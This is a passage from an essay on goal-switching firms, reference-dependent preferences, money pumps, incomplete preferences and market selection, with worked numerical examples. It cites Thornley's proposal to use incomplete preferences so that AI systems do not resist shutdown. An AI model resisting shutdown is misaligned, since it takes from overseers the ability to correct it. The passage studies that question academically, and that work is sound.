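In this version of the losing example, each remedy still adds 2 points to one goal and takes 3 off the other, but each aspiration now shifts halfway to the firm's latest result after every move (a = b = 0.5, c = 0). The firm still starts at (9, 10) with both aspirations at 10.

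| Situation (D, C) | Aspirations (D, C) | Goal attended to | Its shortfall | Its shortfall if aspirations stay at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10) | (10, 10) | delivery | 1 | 1 |
| (11, 7) | (10.5, 8.5) | cost | 1.5 | 3 |
| (8, 9) | (9.25, 8.75) | delivery | 1.25 | 2 |
| (10, 6) | (9.625, 7.375) | cost | 1.375 | 4 |
| (7, 8) | (8.3125, 7.6875) | delivery | 1.3125 | 3 |
| (9, 5) | (8.65625, 6.34375) | cost | 1.34375 | 5 |

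The firm makes the same moves and declines just as fast whether its aspirations are fixed or moving. With fixed aspirations, each goal's shortfall is a point larger every time the firm returns to it, so someone might eventually become concerned. The shortfall levels off when aspirations move.

To see where it settles, call the shortfall s. The remedy raises the goal by 2, which puts it 2 − s above its aspiration. The aspiration then moves halfway, which leaves a surplus of (2 − s)/2. The next remedy, for the other goal, takes off 3 points, and the aspiration again moves halfway towards the result. When the firm returns to the first goal, its shortfall is

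½ × (3 − (2 − s)/2) = 1 + s/4

This equals s when s is 4/3, and each round removes three-quarters of the remaining difference between s and 4/3. When the firm reaches (0, 1), its delivery shortfall will still be about 1.33, whereas it would be 10 if the firm had kept its aspiration at 10. A manager who looked only at shortfalls would think the problem was as minor as it had always been.

Comparing the firm with others makes the decline easier to see. If the three weights are equal and comparable firms stay at 10 on both goals, the shortfalls in the six situations are 1, 2, 1.44, 2.44, 1.94 and 2.94. Each goal's shortfall grows by about half a point between visits, half as fast as with fixed aspirations. But the comparison helps only if the other firms are doing better. If they have the same habits, they will all decline together without noticing.

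When aspirations move, the economist can also include them in the outcome. At (8, 9) the firm accepts the free software and returns to (9, 10), but its aspirations are now 9.125 and 9.375 instead of 10 and 10. A utility function that depends on all four numbers can assign this outcome a different value from the earlier one, so these choices no longer form a cycle.

This is less arbitrary than including the firm's entire history. Under the halfway rule, an aspiration is an average of past results in which each result counts half as much as the one after it. If the economist states the rule in advance, the past contributes only one number per goal. But it is still hard to say what the firm would be maximising. The obvious candidate is satisfaction, meaning the smallest possible shortfall, but the firm's first move raises the shortfall from 1 to 1.5.

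Changing aspirations can harm even a firm that had a utility function. With fixed aspirations, the worst-shortfall firm maximised V and avoided the downward spiral. Now suppose it copies its aspirations from whichever rival it is looking at. At (9, 10) it looks at a rival known for speed and aims for (12, 7). Its largest shortfall is 3, and expediting would cut that to 1, so it moves to (11, 7). Then it looks at a rival known for low prices and aims for (8, 10). Its largest shortfall is again 3, and economising would cut that to 1, so it moves to (8, 9). It has followed its cautious rule at each step and is worse off on both goals than when it started.

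### Munro and Sugden's theory

Economists have studied a similar problem in people who value things more once they own them. In one experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some people coffee mugs and others chocolate bars, and a few minutes later offered to swap. People tended to keep whatever they had. In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden (2001) model a person whose ranking of goods depends on a reference point, such as what she currently owns. When she trades, her reference point moves and her ranking may change with it.

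They first show that an earlier theory by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman allows cycles. In their example, a person can own (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1), where the numbers are quantities of two goods. She judges each exchange by adding the values of the changes it would bring.

| Exchange | Value of change in first good | Value of change in second good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) to (2, 2) | 12 for gaining one | −10 for losing one | 2 |
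| (2, 2) to (3, 1) | 12 for gaining one | −10 for losing one | 2 |
| (3, 1) to (1, 3) | −14 for losing two | 17 for gaining two | 3 |

The total for each exchange is positive, so she accepts all three and ends up where she started. This cycle arises from how she values the first good. Losing one unit would count as −13, and losing two at once counts as only −14. She gains the two units in separate exchanges, each counting as +12, so the gains add up to 24 and outweigh the loss.

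Mr. S.'s three jobs had the same scores, but his preferences cycled in the opposite direction. His cycle came from ignoring small differences in salary, while hers comes from giving small changes disproportionate weight. Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people have cycles like hers.

Their own theory rules out such cycles with an acyclicity condition. If a series of exchanges leads from x to y, and the person is willing to make each one given what she owns at the time, then she must not strictly prefer x when she owns y. For any fixed reference point, her ranking must also be complete and transitive, and she must always prefer more of a good to less.

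The condition is an assumption, so it isn't evidence that real people avoid cycles. Munro and Sugden give two reasons for adopting it. First, people who trade in markets might learn not to have preferences that others can exploit. Second, people are generally reluctant to give up what they have, which discourages cycles because every step in a cycle means giving up one's present position. In a two-step cycle, someone would prefer y when she has x and x when she has y, as the turn-taking firm does with (9, 10) and (10, 9). Knetsch found the opposite pattern.

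But some reluctance to give things up isn't always enough to prevent a cycle. The person in the example counts losing a unit of either good for more than gaining one (13 against 12 for the first good, 10 against 9 for the second), yet she still trades her way back to where she started. To prevent this, her reluctance would have to grow at least in proportion to the size of the loss. If losing two units of the first good counted as −27, slightly more than twice the −13 for losing one, the last exchange would total −10 and she would refuse it.

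The general version has a short proof. Suppose each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and each further unit lost takes away more. The average value of several changes is then never more than the value of the average change. Around a cycle, the changes in each good add up to zero, so the average change is zero and has no value. The totals for the exchanges in the cycle therefore can't add up to more than zero, so they can't all be positive.

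### A stable function beneath shifting preferences

Munro and Sugden also describe a family of preferences in which the person's ranking shifts with what she owns, while a single long-run utility function stays fixed beneath it. The simplest case to calculate is a limiting member of the family. Someone who owns r₁ and r₂ of two goods will exchange them for x₁ and x₂ if

½ × (r₁/x₁ + r₂/x₂) < 1

The expression equals 1 for what she already has, and lower is better. If she owns (2, 8) and somebody offers her (4, 5) in exchange, it equals ½ × (0.5 + 1.6) = 1.05, so she refuses. If she owned (4, 5) and somebody offered her (2, 8), it would equal about 1.31 and she would refuse again, so she prefers whichever of the two she already has.

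Her long-run utility function is the product x₁ × x₂. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product. So if the average of r₁/x₁ and r₂/x₂ is below 1, the product of these ratios must also be below 1, which means x₁ × x₂ is greater than r₁ × r₂. Every exchange she accepts therefore raises the product, so no series of exchanges can return her to where she started. For example, she would accept (4, 6) in exchange for (2, 8), which raises the product from 16 to 24.

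The product is only a weak utility function, because she turned down (4, 5) even though it would have raised the product to 20. She might still reach (4, 5) in smaller steps. From (2, 8) she would accept (2.5, 7), then (3.2, 5.8), and then (4, 5), because her reference point adjusts after each trade and makes the next loss look small. Each step raises the product, so in this case the gradual route benefits her.

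Munro and Sugden prove that, under their conditions, a person who keeps taking worthwhile opportunities from a fixed set of exchanges will approach positions she wouldn't want to leave once there. There may be several such positions, and where she starts can affect where she ends up. The position of Selten's firm also depended on its history, since the firm stayed at (8, 11) after its van had been repaired.

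### Why the result doesn't carry over to aspirations

Munro and Sugden's result depends on the reference point being what the person currently owns, so it may not extend to a firm's aspiration levels. If it did, the firm's ranking would shift with its aspirations, but a stable function would lie underneath. They note that the reference point could instead be what the person is used to consuming. Someone who buys a newspaper every morning doesn't yet own today's copy when she reaches the news-stand, but might still feel its absence as a loss. They treat that case as equivalent to habit formation and don't apply their results on trading to it.

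Aspirations that follow past results are closer to habits. When the firm arrives at (11, 7), its aspirations are at (10.5, 8.5), so it compares its options with a point other than its current position. Reluctance to fall below a reference point keeps an agent in place only if the agent is already there. The firm is below its aspiration on cost, so the same reluctance pushes it to move.

The person with the product function shows that a delay is enough to break the result. Suppose she is used to (2, 8) but now has (4, 4), perhaps because a shop ran out of the second good. Relative to what she is used to, (4, 4) scores 1.25 and (2, 7) scores about 1.07. Lower is better, so she would accept (2, 7) in exchange for (4, 4), which lowers the product from 16 to 14. Her choices no longer always raise her long-run utility, even though her preferences from any given reference point haven't changed.

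The turn-taking firm's more basic problem, which faster adjustment wouldn't fix, is that it ignores what it gives up. Munro and Sugden's consumer weighs what she gives up in every exchange, even when her reference point makes her value it less. If the firm's aspirations caught up with its results immediately, it would have no shortfalls and would stop making changes, but after the next late delivery it would start again, still ignoring what it sacrificed.

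## Whether anyone could exploit the agent

A firm that ignores what it sacrifices doesn't always end up worse off. If each remedy adds 3 points to one goal and takes only 2 from the other, the turn-taking firm moves from (9, 10) to (12, 8) and then to (10, 11), gaining a point on each goal.

The more cautious firms never reach that point because neither will expedite at (9, 10). The veto firm refuses because expediting lowers cost control, and the worst-shortfall firm refuses because its largest shortfall would rise from 1 to 2.

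| Rule | Remedies that add 2 and take off 3 | Remedies that add 3 and take off 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | falls to (8, 9) in two moves and keeps falling | reaches (10, 11) in two moves |
| Veto | stays at (9, 10) | stays at (9, 10) |
| Worst-shortfall | stays at (9, 10) | stays at (9, 10) |

The worst-shortfall firm makes some progress when it is further behind. With the better remedies, it would go from (5, 10) to (8, 8) and then stop, because either remedy would leave a shortfall of 4. The turn-taking firm would continue through (11, 6), (9, 9) and (12, 7) to (10, 10). So turn-taking exposes a firm to sure losses, while the other two rules make it miss gains.

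All three firms would do well in both columns if they judged the two remedies as a package. Under every rule, a firm would accept the better pair, which adds a point to each goal, and reject the worse pair, which takes a point off each. Even the turn-taking firm would reject the worse pair, because it lowers delivery. But a firm can only judge the remedies this way if both are available together and somebody has the authority to approve both. Packages also wouldn't stop the turn-taking firm from giving up 20 points of cost control for one of delivery.

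### Committees whose members can veto

The veto firm has incomplete preferences, and *Why Subagents?* treats an agent like this as a committee. One member cares only about delivery, the other only about cost, and both must consent to any change. No trader can lead this committee through a series of changes back to where it started, because every change it accepts raises D + C.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many situations if they contain no cycles. He places the situations in a space with one axis for each member, so that the agent prefers one situation to another exactly when the first is higher on every axis. The smallest number of axes needed is called the order dimension. The person choosing pizza toppings needs two. An agent with a complete ranking needs only one, so the worst-shortfall firm is a committee of one. No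 committee of any size can represent the turn-taking firm when its moves form a cycle, because each move would have to go higher on every axis, and the firm could then never return to where it started.

The committee's situation may include things an outsider can't see. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which is very hard to exploit even though no utility function describes it. Each trade changes how wealth is divided among the traders, so the market's later choices depend on its earlier trades, even if prices end up the same. The market as a whole is protected because the traders never agree to a trade that makes one of them worse off.

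### Why the members might give up their vetoes

A committee can be safe from exploitation and still miss gains, as the veto firm does at (9, 10). Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) uses these missed gains to reverse Wentworth's earlier conclusion. It argues that the members would do better if they agreed in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and that such agreements lead to a complete ranking.

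In their example, John and David have to share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is David's favourite and John's least favourite. If they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could agree that John will allow the first swap and David the second. They would then sometimes end up with pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom.

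The agreement could be unfair to one party if one kind of offer comes up more often, so Wentworth and Lorell add a lottery. Suppose a company has 100 branches, 50 at (8, 8) and 50 at (10, 7). Ten of the branches at (8, 8) get a chance to move to (10, 7), which the cost department would veto. Thirty of the branches at (10, 7) get a chance to move to (9, 9), which the delivery department would veto.

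| Agreement | Branches at (8, 8) | Branches at (10, 7) | Branches at (9, 9) | Average delivery | Average cost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40 | 30 | 30 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Delivery gives up its veto in a third of cases | 40 | 50 | 10 | 9.1 | 7.6 |

If both departments simply gave up their vetoes, average delivery would fall and the delivery department would refuse to sign. With the lottery, as many branches arrive at (10, 7) as leave it. On net, ten branches move from (8, 8) to (9, 9), which benefits both departments.

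Wentworth and Lorell argue that a lottery like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and doesn't rank a third against either. If no three options fit that pattern, we can treat all the unranked pairs as ties, and the agent has a full utility function. So the agent's members have a reason to keep negotiating until it has one.

The essay lists several weaknesses in the argument. If the members expect different offers, they may not find a lottery that both like, although they could then bet on their disagreement. Negotiations can also break down. The members are also strangely inconsistent, because they look ahead when they sign the agreement but treat each later offer as if it were the last. The essay suggests that this inconsistency makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the rules in advance.

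The departments of a turn-taking firm have even more reason to negotiate. Both end up worse off in the losing run, so both would gain from a ban on using the two remedies one after the other. But departments that keep their goals separate, as Cyert and March described, are unlikely to negotiate a common ranking.

### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay partly in response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can avoid sure losses without completing its preferences.

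An agent with incomplete preferences can lose out if it is willing to swap one option for another whenever it doesn't rank the new one lower. Suppose it prefers (10, 9) to (10, 8) but doesn't rank (8, 10) against either. It may then exchange (10, 9) for (8, 10), and (8, 10) for (10, 8), which leaves it worse off than when it started.

Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. After giving up (10, 9), the agent refuses (10, 8) and keeps (8, 10). This doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it never preferred (10, 8) to (8, 10).

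This holds in general for an agent that knows which offers are coming, as long as its strict preferences are transitive. If everything it could choose later were worse than what it has now, it would foresee this and keep what it has. So the rule must allow at least one later option. The rule also can't make the agent pass over a better option for a worse one. If a forbidden option were better than an allowed one, the allowed one would also be worse than the option the agent turned down, so the rule would have forbidden it too.

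Thornley's rule is less cautious than a veto. An agent that follows it may move from (9, 10) to (12, 8), because (12, 8) isn't worse, and then economise by moving to (10, 11). If the chance to economise never comes, the agent stays at (12, 8), which is still no worse than (9, 10) by its own ranking.

Petersen objects that Wentworth and Lorell's committee misses gains only because it looks just one trade ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer. An agent that plans for all the offers it expects can avoid ending up with anything worse than it could have had, even though its preferences remain incomplete. Wentworth has replied that anyone using examples with only a few trades is tacitly assuming that many other trades will never come up, but Petersen's results don't depend on the number of trades.

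An agent following Thornley's rule might also turn down so many options over time that it ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this effect is limited when the agent doesn't know in advance which offers it will get.

Thornley and Petersen seem to be right that incomplete preferences don't have to lead to sure losses. By Wentworth and Lorell's argument, members who decide one trade at a time still have a reason to negotiate, but they could also gain by planning ahead.

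This dispute is about agents that refuse to switch in either direction between some options. The turn-taking firm will switch in both directions between (9, 10) and (10, 9), so arguments about incomplete preferences don't apply to it directly. It can still adopt Thornley's rule, though.

Suppose the firm works on whichever goal is failing but refuses any move to a situation that is worse than one it has given up, meaning lower on at least one goal and higher on neither. With the worse remedies, it expedites from (9, 10) to (11, 7) and then refuses to economise, because that would take it to (8, 9), which is worse than (9, 10). With the better remedies, the rule never blocks a move, and the firm reaches (10, 11) as before.

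This firm still has no utility function over delivery and cost. If each remedy moves one point between the goals, the firm will alternate between (9, 10) and (10, 9) forever, since neither is worse than the other. But nobody can make much money from this. If someone charges $1 per move and the firm counts money as a third goal, it will pay once and then stop, because a second move would return it to (9, 10) with $2 less, which is worse than where it began.

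In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden proved more generally that an agent can violate every standard consistency condition and still be invulnerable to money pumps, without missing its opportunities to gain. So an agent that nobody can pump money out of may still lack a utility function.

The protection covers only sure losses. The firm could still give up 20 points of cost control for one point of delivery, because (10, −10) isn't worse than (9, 10) on both goals. The protection also requires the firm to keep a record of what it has given up and share it between departments. The record should include only options the firm chose to give up. If a van breaks down and the firm drops from (9, 10) to (6, 10), expediting would take it to (8, 7). That is worse than (9, 10) on both goals, but it may be the best the firm can now do for delivery.

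### Looking ahead

A turn-taking firm could also protect itself by predicting what it will do next. Suppose that each week it can use one remedy or wait, and it chooses by where the goal that is failing now will stand at the end of the quarter. It is at (9, 10) with two weeks left, delivery is failing, and only the worse remedies are available. If it expedites now, it will economise next week and finish at (8, 9). If it waits, it will expedite in the last week and finish at (11, 7). It waits, because 11 is better than 8 for delivery. It would also wait with more weeks left, for the same reason, so it makes one move all quarter, in the last week, instead of one a week.

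Foresight can also protect Mr. S., who prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, the associate to the assistant, and the full to the associate. Suppose he starts with the full professorship, and the dean will offer these exchanges in turn for $20 each but will stop if he refuses one. Mr. S. knows that if he ever has the associate professorship, he will pay to exchange it for the full one. So he pays $20 for the assistant professorship and refuses the next exchange, which leaves him with a job he prefers to his original one.

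The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works even on someone with foresight. In this version, the dean comes back on three days, whatever Mr. S. did before, and each time offers Mr. S. the job he prefers to his current one for $20. Mr. S. starts as a full professor and reasons backwards from the last day.

| Day | If he accepts | If he refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | he gets a job he prefers to his current one | he keeps his current job | accept |
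| 2 | he will finish two steps further round the cycle | he will finish one step further round | accept |
| 1 | he will finish as a full professor, having paid $60 | he will finish as an associate professor, having paid $40 | accept |

On day 2 he accepts because he always prefers the next job in the cycle to the one before it. On day 1 he accepts because he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, even if it costs him $20 more. He knows exactly what will happen and still pays $60 to end up where he began.

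This reasoning requires Mr. S. to predict what he would do on days 2 and 3 if he refused on day 1. But if refusing is irrational, it is unclear why he should expect to be rational afterwards. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) gives an argument that avoids this problem.

Elga and Gustafsson's argument is about people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Such a person might rather bet on red from an urn in which half the balls are red than on either colour from an urn with unknown proportions. Her preferences can be complete and transitive. But they show that, for some bets X and Y, she prefers X to Y now and knows that she will want Y at least as much as X once she learns whether some event has happened, whatever the answer is.

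A trader can exploit her by first giving her a slightly worse version of X, which she can keep for free. The trader then offers to lock in that bet for a small fee. If she refuses, she will learn the answer and can then swap the bet for Y, which she will by then prefer. Suppose refusing were rational. She would then reach the second choice without having made a mistake, so she could expect to choose rationally and take Y. But she now prefers paying the fee to ending up with Y, so refusing can't be rational. She therefore pays, although she could have kept the same bet for free by turning down both offers. This argument only requires her to predict what she would do after a rational choice.

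A firm that knows its attention will shift faces a similar problem. Suppose it is working on delivery in June and knows that by July it will be working on cost and will sell its vans cheaply to a dealer. It might pay the dealer $500 in June for a contract that rules out the sale, when it could have kept the vans for free by not selling them. Elga and Gustafsson assume that only new information changes their agent's choices and that she wants the same outcomes throughout. But a firm whose aims really change between June and July may have a good reason to restrict its later choices.

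Cyert and March's firm wouldn't pay the $500, because it doesn't look ahead. But Elga and Gustafsson also describe a money pump for agents that treat every offer as if it were the last. The agent swaps its bet for one it prefers, then learns something and swaps that for a slightly worse version of the original. In the losing run, the firm likewise gives up (9, 10) for (11, 7), and then (11, 7) for (8, 9). This pump fits the turn-taking firm much better than the classic one does, because the classic one assumes fixed preferences.

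The firm wouldn't need to pay for a contract if it could make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. In June it would decide to keep the vans, and in July the cost department would leave them alone. The July decision would then depend on delivery as well as cost, so the firm would have given up local rationality for the vans. Foresight and Thornley's rule also require somebody to keep track of both goals. But none of these defences requires the firm to set a rate of exchange between its goals, so they require much less than a full utility function would.

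### Whether competition would stop a trader

Even an agent with no defences loses money to a trader only if the trader can set the price. The trader described earlier sold the turn-taking firm two vans for $3,000 and later bought three back for $2,000. If vans normally cost $1,000 each, a rival would offer the firm two for $2,900, and further competition would push the price down towards $2,000. When the firm wanted to sell, dealers would bid the price of three vans up towards $3,000. The firm could then buy and sell vans all year without losing money.

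*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a theorem of this kind for people whose preferences change over time. In a competitive equilibrium, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, though a monopolist could exploit some of the same people. The theorem assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning that a person values each period's consumption separately and adds up the values. It allows people to have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including wrong ones.

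Suppose a woman has $30,000 to spend in year 1, $20,000 in year 2 and $10,000 in year 3. Each year she gives later years half the weight of the present one, and her satisfaction in each year is the logarithm of her spending. In year 1 she would like to spend equal amounts in years 2 and 3, but she doesn't realise that in year 2 she will again favour the present. If there is a single trader, he offers her the cheapest plan she will accept each time. If traders compete, they will exchange a dollar in one year for a dollar in any other.

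| Her plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Single trader, after the trade in year 1 | $29,100 | $14,600 | $14,600 |
| Single trader, after the trade in year 2 | $29,100 | $18,400 | $9,200 |
| Competing traders, after the trade in year 1 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Competing traders, after the trade in year 2 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

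The single trader leaves her with less in every year and keeps about $3,300. With competing traders, she changes her mind just as often but ends up exactly where she started. Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of sure losses therefore doesn't show whether someone has standard preferences.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the turn-taking firm, because the firm's preferences aren't time-separable. The goal it attends to depends on its earlier moves. But the reasoning about prices still applies whenever the firm buys and sells at the same market price.

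Competition offers less protection when trading is costly. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that sure losses are possible when there are transaction costs, but plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour. If every purchase or sale of a van costs $100 in paperwork, a firm that buys a van each spring and sells it each autumn loses $200 a year, however many dealers there are. A firm that foresaw the autumn sale might not buy the van, but the turn-taking firm doesn't foresee it, so transaction costs can hurt it.

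Competition also can't stop the losing run, because the run can happen without a trader. Rival courier companies may lower the price of expediting, but they can't stop the firm from expediting when doing so harms cost control more than it helps delivery.

### Losses measured in shopping data

Echenique and colleagues estimated how much money a trader could extract from real shoppers. They looked for cycles in each shopper's purchases and divided the profit a trader could make from each cycle by what the shopper spent in it. The shopper described earlier, who could have bought the same goods for $8 instead of $10, would score 20%.

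The data covered food purchases by 494 households at four shops in an American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 made inconsistent choices at least once. The typical loss was about 6% of spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Losses tended to be larger for poorer, older and less educated households.

Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four baskets, because 26 baskets allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) estimated the average loss over cycles of every length by putting the baskets in random orders and checking the cycles that each order contained. The average loss across the 396 households was 6.1% and the median was 5.5%, so including longer cycles made almost no difference. The loss on each household's worst cycle averaged 9.4%, with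 a maximum of 40%.

These figures describe a typical cycle, so they don't measure how much a trader could take in total. Lanier and colleagues let their trader exploit the whole record of purchases and some inconsistencies that the other measure ignores, and note that this makes their measure of loss larger.

However, some of the losses may not be real. The data recorded shelf prices and missed many coupons, and errors of that size could have produced all of them. Even when Echenique and colleagues assumed errors only a fifth as large, about 5% of the losses could be distinguished from error, though the statistical test tends to miss real inconsistencies.

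They also considered a shopper who switches between two utility functions, which is close to what a goal switcher does. A trader could profit from this shopper after even a tiny price change in the right direction. The more the two functions disagreed about what to buy, the more the trader could make. If tastes change with the seasons, losses should be larger between summer and winter than between two colder seasons. But when Echenique and colleagues separated ice cream from other foods, the average loss was 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring.

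One possible reason is that shops often cut prices when demand is highest. A shopper who buys more ice cream in summer, when it is cheap, looks consistent even if her tastes have changed. Switching leads to a measured loss only when the shopper buys more of something when it is relatively expensive.

This could easily happen to a firm that waits for deliveries to run late before it hires couriers. If many firms run late in December, couriers will be expensive just when it wants them. Suppose a courier run costs $12 in December and $8 in January, while a slow freight load costs $8 in December and $12 in January. The firm buys 8 courier runs and 2 freight loads in December, then 2 courier runs and 8 freight loads in January. It spends $112 each month, but the same purchases in the opposite order would have cost $88 a month, so by this measure it loses 21%. Whether it really wasted that money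 depends on whether a courier run in January would have been as useful as one in December.

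## Whether selection would remove the agent

A firm that wastes 6% of its spending may never notice, but the waste could still drive it out of business if its competitors avoid that waste. They could charge less, or keep more of their earnings and expand. Economists have long argued that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they were maximising profits. If they are right, the turn-taking firm would eventually disappear even if no trader tried to exploit it.

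### The argument from competition

Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the selection argument in 1953. A firm whose behaviour happens to maximise its returns will prosper and gain the resources to expand, whether or not its managers calculate anything, while other firms will lose resources. Economists can assume that firms maximise profits because those that don't will not last.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made the weaker claim that firms survive if they make positive profits, even if these aren't the largest possible. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, the only people still driving are on that road, and an economist could have predicted this without assuming that any of them knew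 where the petrol was.

Alchian also warned against treating long survival as proof of good methods. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. So a turn-taking firm that is a century old may have good methods, or it may be a lucky survivor from a large group.

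Selection could favour firms that survive, firms that grow faster than their rivals or firms that choose consistently. Only selection for consistency would directly favour firms with a utility function, and consistency alone doesn't keep a firm in business. For example, a firm that always tried to worsen both its delivery performance and its cost control would pass the no-cycle test but soon lose its customers.

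A firm can also maximise its expected profit and still grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose a firm stakes all its capital every year on a venture that is equally likely to multiply it by 2.2 or by 0.4. Its expected capital grows by 30% a year. But one good year and one bad year leave it with 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 of what it had, so after ten good years and ten bad ones it has 28% of its original capital. A rival that earns a steady 5% a year will have 265% of its original capital after the same 20 years. The first firm is consistent, since it always maximises its expected capital, but it will almost certainly fall behind in the long run.

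Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe the same problem among investors. When everyone follows a fixed rule for saving and investing, the market favours the rule that makes its user's share of total wealth grow fastest on average. Investors with rational rules can lose out to those with irrational ones. More encouragingly, if investors are equally patient and can trade on every possible event, those with correct beliefs survive whatever their attitude to risk. But this result assumes that they all already maximise expected utility, so it can't show that selection would produce such investors.

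### Rules and single actions

The economist Sidney Winter, who developed the theory of selection among firms in the 1960s and 1970s, objected that selection acts on rules of behaviour, whereas Friedman's argument is about actions. A market rewards a firm for what it did under the conditions it happened to meet, but the firm then carries its rule into new conditions, where the same rule may lead to a bad action.

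For example, the turn-taking firm overtakes the more cautious firms when remedies add more than they take away, and falls behind when remedies do net harm. If several good years come first, competition may remove the cautious firms before anyone finds out how the turn-taking firm copes with bad years.

Selection also can't favour one rule over another if both lead to the same actions. The turn-taking and worst-shortfall firms both expedite when delivery is far below its target, so a market in which delivery is always that low would give neither firm an advantage.

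### Profit maximisers that go bankrupt

Radner's theorem about putting out fires concerned a manager's survival. He later modelled the survival of whole firms. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that a profit-maximising firm in their model is certain to fail.

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm's earnings are random, and it goes bankrupt when its capital reaches zero. Its owner decides how much to pay out in dividends and how much to keep. They define profit as the expected value of all future dividends, with later dividends discounted. They chose this over earnings because an owner who maximised earnings would never pay anything out, so the investors would get nothing.

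Each dollar kept in the firm makes bankruptcy less likely, but investors don't receive it. Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns, so extra capital becomes less useful as the firm grows. The owner therefore does best to keep all earnings until capital reaches a certain level and then pay out everything above it. Because capital never rises beyond that level, a long enough run of losses can always bankrupt the firm, and such a run will eventually occur.

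A simplified version shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a firm gains $1 million in a year with probability 0.6 and loses $1 million with probability 0.4, and its owner pays out everything above $3 million. Three losing years in a row will ruin the firm whatever its capital, and the probability of this in any given three years is 0.4³ = 0.064. Its chance of lasting 300 years is therefore at most 0.936¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. If it starts with $3 million, its average life is about 21 years. If its owner never paid a dividend, it would have a 70% chance of lasting forever.

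A firm can pay dividends and still have a chance of lasting forever. Let m be its average yearly earnings, s their variance, w its yearly dividend and y its starting capital. If these rates stay constant and m is greater than w, the probability that it never fails is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

With average earnings of 2, a variance of 10, a dividend of 1 and starting capital of 10, all in millions of dollars, the probability that the firm never fails is about 86%. With starting capital of 20, it is about 98%. If the firm paid out its full average earnings of 2, it would be certain to fail.

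Dutta and Radner show that investors won't necessarily prevent this by refusing to fund anyone who doesn't maximise profits. If some firms are much more productive than others, the most productive ones can pay investors the market return and have money left over. Their owners can use it to hold more capital than a profit maximiser would.

Cautious firms accumulate over time. Suppose that every year ten profit maximisers start up, with an average life of 21 years, along with one cautious firm that has a 70% chance of lasting forever. There will be about 210 profit maximisers at any time, but at least 700 cautious firms after 1,000 years and at least 7,000 after 10,000 years. Dutta and Radner conclude that practically all surviving firms will eventually be ones that don't maximise profits, although in this example that would take thousands of years.

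The result depends on bankruptcy being final. If investors could cheaply put new money into a bankrupt firm, a string of losses wouldn't put it out of business.

It also gives less support to goal switching than it might appear to. The surviving firms don't maximise profits, but they may well maximise something else, such as their chance of survival, and so have a utility function. The model's profit maximiser looks like a goal switcher even though its goal is fixed. When its capital is almost gone, it chooses projects as if it cared only about survival, and when it is rich, it chooses those with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk.

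### Profit maximisers that take over

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their main model nothing is random, and owners foresee prices perfectly. Firms can't borrow, so they grow only by reinvesting what they earn. Each firm follows its own rule for turning money into products, and doubling its inputs doubles its output.

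Their theorem compares two owners by each one's return on an extra dollar invested, multiplied by that owner's discount factor, which measures patience. If the result is persistently higher for one owner, the other's share of all the capital shrinks to zero. So if the owners are equally patient and only one firm maximises profits, that firm drives out the other as long as its returns are never lower and keep exceeding the other's by some fixed proportion.

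A turn-taking firm can outgrow a more profitable one if its owner is more patient. Suppose a profit-maximising firm turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.90, while a turn-taking firm turns each dollar into $1.06 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. Multiplying each firm's return by its owner's discount factor gives 0.99 for the profit-maximising firm and 1.007 for the turn-taking firm. If these figures persist, the turn-taking firm takes over, because its owner leaves more money in the business.

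Blume and Easley also doubt that a market of surviving maximisers would work the way textbooks describe. As some firms grow, prices change, and a different firm may become the most profitable. The market may then cycle without settling down, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Adding investors doesn't necessarily help. If they all have correct expectations, they never fund badly run firms, so there are none for selection to remove. If some have wrong expectations, they can keep funding such firms, and in some of Blume and Easley's examples these investors grow richer.

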